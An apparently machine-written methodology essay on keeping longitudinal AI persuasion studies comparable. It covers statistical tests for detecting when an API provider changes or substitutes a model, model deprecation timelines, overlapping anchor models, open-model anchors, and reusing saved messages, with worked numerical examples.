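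Open models are no safer when somebody else hosts them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that stability differs greatly both between providers of the same named model and within single providers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined resellers that claim to offer well-known models. On two sets of test questions, one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from those of the official models.

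### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer is not evidence of a changed model. The group has to compare the distributions of answers from the two dates. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for comparing such distributions using ordinary text output. The test needs a reference sample, which can be generated from published weights or collected from the same service at an earlier date. For a closed model such as A, the group would use the answers it saved in wave 1.

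The test works as follows.

1. In wave 1, the group sends A 25 fixed prompts 10 times each and saves the 250 short answers.
2. In wave 2, it sends the same prompts with the same settings and saves another 250.
3. It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and records the share of positions at which they match.
4. It calculates the average match within last year's answers, within this year's, and between the two years. The distance between the years is:

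distance = within last year + within this year − 2 × between years

5. It mixes all 500 answers, divides them at random into two sets of 250, and recalculates the distance. It repeats this many times.

Suppose answers match at 30% of positions within last year's sample, 32% within this year's and 28% between the two. The distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.06. If only 10 of 1,000 random divisions produce a distance that large, the p-value is about 0.01. The group then has good evidence that A's answers have changed.

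In simulations with 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions of open models with a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its model's text.) The test had more than a 50% chance of detecting fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) after a single pass through 1,000 examples. But it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit versions of the same weights.

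Those figures come from comparing tokens, the word fragments that models produce. Most services return plain text, so an outside group usually has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power to detect quantization and watermarks. Even with characters, Gao and colleagues detected every substitution of one model for another, except between models in Meta's Llama family, where they missed about a quarter. A change in the model behind an alias is therefore harder to detect when the new model is a close relative of the old one.

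Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven failed because their answers matched the published weights at neither full nor 16-bit precision. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than a dollar.

A significant result doesn't show that persuasiveness changed, because a model could start its sentences differently and persuade just as well. On a set of coding tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A model could also pass the test and persuade less, if the change appears only in long conversations or on topics outside the test prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models*, which used the same method, warns that a pass does not certify that the service is running the right model.

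Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If the group tests A ten times during a wave with a 5% false alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. At 0.5% per test, it is about 5%.

### Cheaper and more specialised tests

Later methods try to find smaller changes with fewer requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, ask for a single token and record the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. This method could detect one step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many services don't reveal these probabilities, and they aren't available for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

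*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for prompts on which the model is nearly tied between two next tokens. A tiny change in the model can then noticeably shift how often it gives each answer. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only test, and its developers tested it on 131 services from 34 providers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) likewise uses five simple questions with a small set of possible answers and needs 250 requests to check a service against saved references.

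A provider might also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services.

That is sensitive enough for the puzzle. If 10% of A's conversations went to a model that persuaded nobody, A's score would fall only from 7 to 6.3. To lower it by 2 points, the provider would have to send at least 29% of conversations to such a model.

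However, *API-TAIL* deliberately ignores legitimate differences in settings, because a customer who pays for a model mainly wants to know whether the provider has swapped it. A research group using an anchor needs a stricter test, because even a legitimate change of temperature can alter a persuasion score. Comparing this year's answers directly with last year's suits that purpose better.

### Keeping the old model the same

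The group should request a snapshot by name and specify every setting it can, including those it would have left at their defaults. Users can't control every setting. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, and Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that Claude Opus 4.1 accepts either of two settings that control randomness, but not both in the same request. The group should record these limits because it can't tell later whether the provider changed a value it couldn't see.

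It should also save each request and answer in full, with the date, the model name the service returned, any refusal and how long the answer took. Dates matter because changes can be brief. A group that knew when its conversations took place could have removed those from the 25 days when the Extended setting was too low and compared A and B on the remaining days.

Logs of real conversations can't replace fixed test prompts, because a change in the answers may come from what people wrote, as with answer lengths on Chatbot Arena. If the prompts are identical in both waves, participants can't have caused the change.

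The best test prompts resemble the study. The group could save the first part of 25 conversations from wave 1, including the system prompt and the participants' messages, and ask A to write the next reply ten times for each. Some of these conversations should be cut off late, because a long exchange might expose problems that a single question would miss. The group should run the test before each wave, so that it can delay the wave if A has changed, and repeat it during the wave.

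These tests are far cheaper than measuring the change on people, because they take 250 short answers per wave instead of thousands of participants.

If the test finds a change, the group should first try to restore the old settings. If it can run A with both the old and current settings, it can assign some wave 2 participants to each version and measure the difference, as with the old and new set-ups in the exam example. Otherwise, it can still report B's lead over A as currently served, but it shouldn't use A to measure panel drift. Counting the factual claims in A's saved conversations, as in the earlier check for outdated facts, may give a rough idea of the error's size.

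Hosting an open model gives the group the most control. The group should keep the weights, the software that runs them, the numerical precision and the template that turns a conversation into the model's input, because a change in any of these can alter the answers. But the best open model may be a poor match for B.

A reasonable compromise is to use both. Suppose a self-hosted model falls by 3 points between waves while A falls by 5. The extra 2 points could come from a serving change to A or from a drop in the panel's opinion of A in particular. If A's answers to the fixed prompts have also changed, a serving change is the more likely explanation. If they haven't, the panel becomes a more plausible cause, although the test might have missed a serving change.

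### The model or the product?

So far, the group has tried to remove every change the provider makes. That is right for testing a model, but most people use models through products such as ChatGPT, where the provider chooses the system prompt, the reasoning time and sometimes the model itself.

The API and ChatGPT versions of a model can differ even when they share a name. OpenAI's *Models* catalogue has separate entries for GPT-5 and for the GPT-5 model used in ChatGPT. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation, with more direct answers and less formatting. A sycophancy score measured through the API might therefore describe a version that few members of the public use.

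When researchers study a product, some changes in serving settings are part of what they want to measure. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its personality more conversational. The effect of that change could be the main finding of a study of how much ChatGPT flatters its users, but researchers studying the bare model would have to remove it as a source of error.

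But a product that changes can't also be the anchor. Suppose that a group tests ChatGPT as users meet it and finds a persuasive effect of 8 points in both years. It also runs A through the API with fixed settings, and A falls from 10 to 7. If drift is parallel and A is unchanged, the product has become more persuasive by:

(8 − 8) − (7 − 10) = 3 points

Those 3 points include the effects of new weights, a new system prompt and every other change to the product. To measure the effect of the model alone, the group would need another arm that used the new model with last year's system prompt and settings.

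Differences between accounts also matter in product tests, because participants who all "use ChatGPT" may be talking to different systems on the same day. In 2025, OpenAI's router sent sensitive parts of some ChatGPT conversations to a different model. In March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, some subscribers' default in ChatGPT Work, one of ChatGPT's modes, could be GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort, while others had GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

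If the group wants to describe what users experience, it should keep this variety and recruit people with the same mix of plans as the public. If it supplies the accounts itself, it should use one plan, give each participant a new account and record which model answered.

Whether to test the bare model or the product depends on the decision the result will inform. A developer deciding whether a model's abilities call for safeguards should test the bare model, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible, because a campaign could use the API with its own system prompt. A regulator worried about flattery in everyday use should test the product. In either case, the model re-tested to link one year's results to the next should be a bare model with fixed settings.

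## What can be done once the old model is withdrawn?

Even a bare model with fixed settings can't be re-tested once its provider stops serving it. If that had happened to A before wave 2, the research group would have had only last year's 10 and this year's 9, with no way to tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the panel. The group's options would have depended mostly on what it had done while A was still available.

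### How long models stay available

A company can remove a model from a consumer product long before it ends API access. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed both models from ChatGPT's menu on 13 February 2026 but kept them in the API. OpenAI set 14 January 2027 as the end of API access to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the versions Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The February date matters to researchers who study ChatGPT as a product, and the January date to those who use GPT-4o as an anchor.

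OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. However, it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days. Anthropic gave just over six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2026.

Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest date Google might withdraw each model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that was 16 October 2026, but the model stayed available until 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices. Some models last only weeks. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, for example, and replaced it in October.

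| Model | Version or release date | API access ends | Months available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 | 4 weeks |
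| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 2 | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 | 2 weeks |

Models with these lifetimes are often withdrawn before a group that tests once a year can run them twice. To link two waves, a model has to run in both, first as the new model and then as the old one. If a model comes out at a random point in the year and stays available for L months, where L is between 12 and 24, the chance that it is available for two annual waves is (L − 12) / 12. This chance is one in six for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one in three for GPT-5. If the group tested every six months, both models would be available for at least two waves.

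Providers also differ in how they handle requests after the end date. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the group would notice at once. Google instead sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a group that missed the notice could collect a full set of conversations with the wrong anchor. If A were replaced this way by a model as persuasive as B, A would appear to score 9, and the group would report no gap between the models and a panel drift of −1. The fixed test prompts from the previous section should reveal the swap.

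Models are sometimes withdrawn without notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier. A group using Fable 5 as its anchor could not have run a wave in late June, and if it had waited until July, it would have tested an altered service.

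### Preserved weights and access for researchers

*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A withdrawn model could therefore return, but until then outsiders can't run it. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models public grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research, particularly comparisons between past and present models, and hopes to make past models public again at some point.

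Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of claude.ai can still talk to the model, and researchers can request API access, which Anthropic intends to "grant liberally". It has not promised the same for other models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) mentions API access to certain other retired models "in special cases". OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

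Opus 3 is an attractive reference model because two of the 2024 persuasion studies tested it, although its knowledge is now well out of date. The other four Claude models in Anthropic's 2024 study are no longer on the public API. Of the models tested in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, Anthropic has retired both Claude models, Google has rerouted requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to another model, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are due to be withdrawn by mid-January 2027. Other researchers will therefore be unable to repeat most of that study's comparisons on a new panel, even with its exact questions and prompts.

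### Handing over from one anchor to the next

A group can prepare for withdrawals by overlapping its anchor models. It runs A and B together in wave 2 while A is still available, then B and C in wave 3, and so on. Suppose the models' effects are as follows.

| Wave | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A: 7 | B: 9 | 2 |
| 3 | B: 8 | C: 9 | 1 |
| 4 | C: 7 | D: 10 | 3 |
| 5 | D: 9 | E: 10 | 1 |

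Over the four new generations, the gaps add up to 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7 points in E's favour, even though A's raw score in wave 1 and E's in wave 5 are both 10. This total assumes parallel drift at every link, meaning that each gap would have stayed the same on later panels.

With 1,000 people per arm, each gap has a standard error of 1.1. If every wave recruits new people, the four errors are independent, and the standard error of the total is:

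√4 × 1.1 = 2.2

The 95% confidence interval for E's lead runs from about 2.6 to 11.4 points. On these assumptions, E is almost certainly more persuasive than A, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Random errors partly cancel out across links, but biases in the same direction add up. Suppose people have used each older model at home for a year, and this familiarity makes it half a point less persuasive. Every link then overstates the newer model's lead by 0.5 points, and the chain of four links overstates E's lead over A by 2 points. If familiarity had no further effect after the first year, a direct comparison of A and E in wave 5 would overstate E's lead by only 0.5 points. It would also have a standard error of 1.1 instead of 2.2.

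The group can't make that comparison once A is withdrawn, but it could run a permanent anchor, P, beside A in wave 2 and beside E in wave 5. The difference between E's lead over P and A's lead over P depends on four averages, so its standard error is 1.6 regardless of the number of waves in between. A chain of two links has the same standard error, and a longer chain has a larger one.

### What a missed overlap costs

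Suppose the provider suspends B just before wave 3, so the group can run only C. B scored 9 in wave 2 and C scores 9 in wave 3, which looks like no improvement. Re-testing B in wave 3 would have shown that its score had fallen to 8 and that C was 1 point ahead. Missing that point lowers the estimate of E's lead over A from 7 points to 6.

The error could easily be larger, because the missing link leaves a whole year's panel drift in the total. The sampling error stays at 2.2, since the control groups of waves 2 and 3 now link A to C. But if a year's drift is typically about 2 points, the overall error becomes:

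√(2.2² + 2²) ≈ 3.0

Recruiting more people would reduce only the 2.2. Later waves can't fix the link between B and C either, because they compare C only with its successors.

Running two older models from different providers in each wave protects against the loss of one. Keeping A for wave 3, if it is still available, also lets the group compare A and C directly, without relying on B.

When C comes out, the group can run a small extra study with only B and C and no control group, without waiting for its next scheduled wave. Running it soon after C's release is better than running it after B's retirement notice. Anthropic advises customers to move to active models for "the highest level of support and reliability", and Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before its retirement date.

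### Retired models and Chatbot Arena's rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks hundreds of models, but most pairs of them have never been compared directly. Its statistical model therefore relies on chains of comparisons. If A usually beats B, and B and C are evenly matched, it infers that A would usually beat C. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

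They argue that these removals can make the rankings unreliable when visitors' questions change. For example, suppose A beats B in 60% of contests and then retires. Visitors later start asking more programming questions, on which B is better, so B would now beat A in 60% of contests. A new model, C, is evenly matched with B on these questions. Combining A's old result against B with B's new result against C implies that A would beat C 60% of the time, but on today's questions A would win only 40%.

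Removals can also leave groups of models with few or no opponents in common. If no chain of votes connects two groups, the votes cannot show how a model in one compares with a model in the other. The persuasion study has a similar problem after a missed overlap, although its control groups still provide a weak link.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and denied treating providers unfairly. The mathematical problem exists whoever is right about fairness, but its practical effect may have been modest. Chen and colleagues found steady win shares for 2024, which suggests that old comparisons between unchanged models were not yet out of date, although this finding covers only pairs that visitors continued to see.

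### An open model as a permanent anchor

Nobody can withdraw an open model that the group has saved and runs on its own machines. Other researchers can also test the same model, which is impossible with a closed model once its developer retires it.

Suppose that P, an open model, scored 6 in wave 1 beside A's 10. By wave 2, A has gone, P scores 3 and B scores 9. The gap between A and B is then:

(9 − 3) − (10 − 6) = 2

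This estimate matches the gap the group would have found by running A itself, but it is weaker because its standard error is 1.6 instead of 1.1 and it assumes that A's lead over P would have stayed at 4 points.

P also has to be in the study before A is withdrawn. If the group first ran P in wave 2, it would know how B compares with P but not how A compared with P. The best time to add an open model is therefore the first wave, even though it may seem unnecessary then.

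The open model, P, shouldn't be too weak. If P moved people by only 2 points in wave 1 and the panel then became 3 points harder to persuade, P's effect would probably fall to about zero, and the measured drift would be only −2 points instead of −3. But P may not need to be near the frontier in general ability, as Qwen1.5-7B's results in the 2024 scaling study suggest.

A permanent anchor ages, while each model in a chain is fairly recent. The group can run both and compare their estimates. If E is 7 points above A when measured through the chain and 9 points above when measured through the open model, the difference is within the range of chance. If the two estimates move further apart with every wave, a likely cause is P's outdated facts or a bias accumulating in the chain.

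### Messages written by people

The group can also commission persuasive messages from people and show them in every wave. Because the group owns the text, no company can change or withdraw it. These messages would show whether the panel had become harder to persuade in general, but they would miss changes specific to AI, such as panelists trusting chatbots less or tiring of A's style.

Human-written messages may also have effects too small to track well. In the 2026 experiments, ordinary people's live chats had a 4.7-point effect. If a human-written message had the same effect and lost 30% of it between waves, as A did, the fall would be 1.4 points. Detecting that would take about 9,900 people per arm in each wave, compared with about 2,200 for A's 3-point fall. Messages from skilled debaters would probably have larger effects and need fewer people.

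### Showing saved messages to new participants

Text that A wrote before its withdrawal is a closer substitute. If last year's participants each read one message from A, this year's can read exactly the same messages, much as exam boards re-mark old essays.

A live conversation can't be repeated in this way, because each reply depends on what the participant has just written. Suppose that last year someone objected to a housing policy because of its cost, and A replied with budget figures. Those figures wouldn't address the objection of a new participant who is worried about traffic. The group could show new participants last year's whole conversation, but they would then be reading someone else's exchange.

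For sycophancy ratings, saved text can replace the old model almost completely. The group writes 200 messages from imaginary users, such as accounts of a quarrel, and saves A's answers before A is withdrawn. B later answers the same messages, and the panel rates both sets in the same wave. The group can then compare A and B directly, even years after A's withdrawal. However, the ratings measure only how sycophantic the answers seem to readers, not to people in the conversation.

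A single persuasive message usually has a smaller effect than a conversation, as was true of GPT-4o in 2025. If the effect of saved messages falls, the effect of live conversations may therefore have fallen by more.

The group can measure the relationship by running both versions while A is still available, for example by having some participants in each wave talk to A and others read its saved messages.

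| | Live A | A's saved messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Wave 2 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Wave 3 | withdrawn | 3.6 |

In the first wave, saved messages have 60% of the effect of a conversation. The second wave tests whether that ratio lasts, and here it does (4.2 / 7 = 60%). In wave 3, the group can estimate that live A would have scored 3.6 / 0.6 = 6, with a standard error of 1.9 even if the ratio is exactly right.

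If the group had assumed equal changes in points, it would have subtracted the 0.6-point fall in the saved messages' effect from live A's 7 and estimated 6.4. Between waves 1 and 2, the two versions' effects fell by 3 points and 1.8 points, which favours the ratio. But a study would need about 13,600 people per arm in each wave to have an 80% chance of detecting that 1.2-point difference, or about 4,900 after adjusting for starting opinions. Most groups will therefore have to report both estimates.

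The messages should be a random sample of A's output rather than its best work, and there should be enough of them that one unusually good argument has little effect. New participants should read them, since returning ones may remember the text.

The linking wave should also include live and saved versions of B. If B's strength lies in answering objections, it might score 9 in conversation but only 4.2 with saved messages, the same as A. Comparing only saved messages would then miss B's whole advantage, while comparing live B with A's saved messages would count the benefit of conversation as an improvement in the model.
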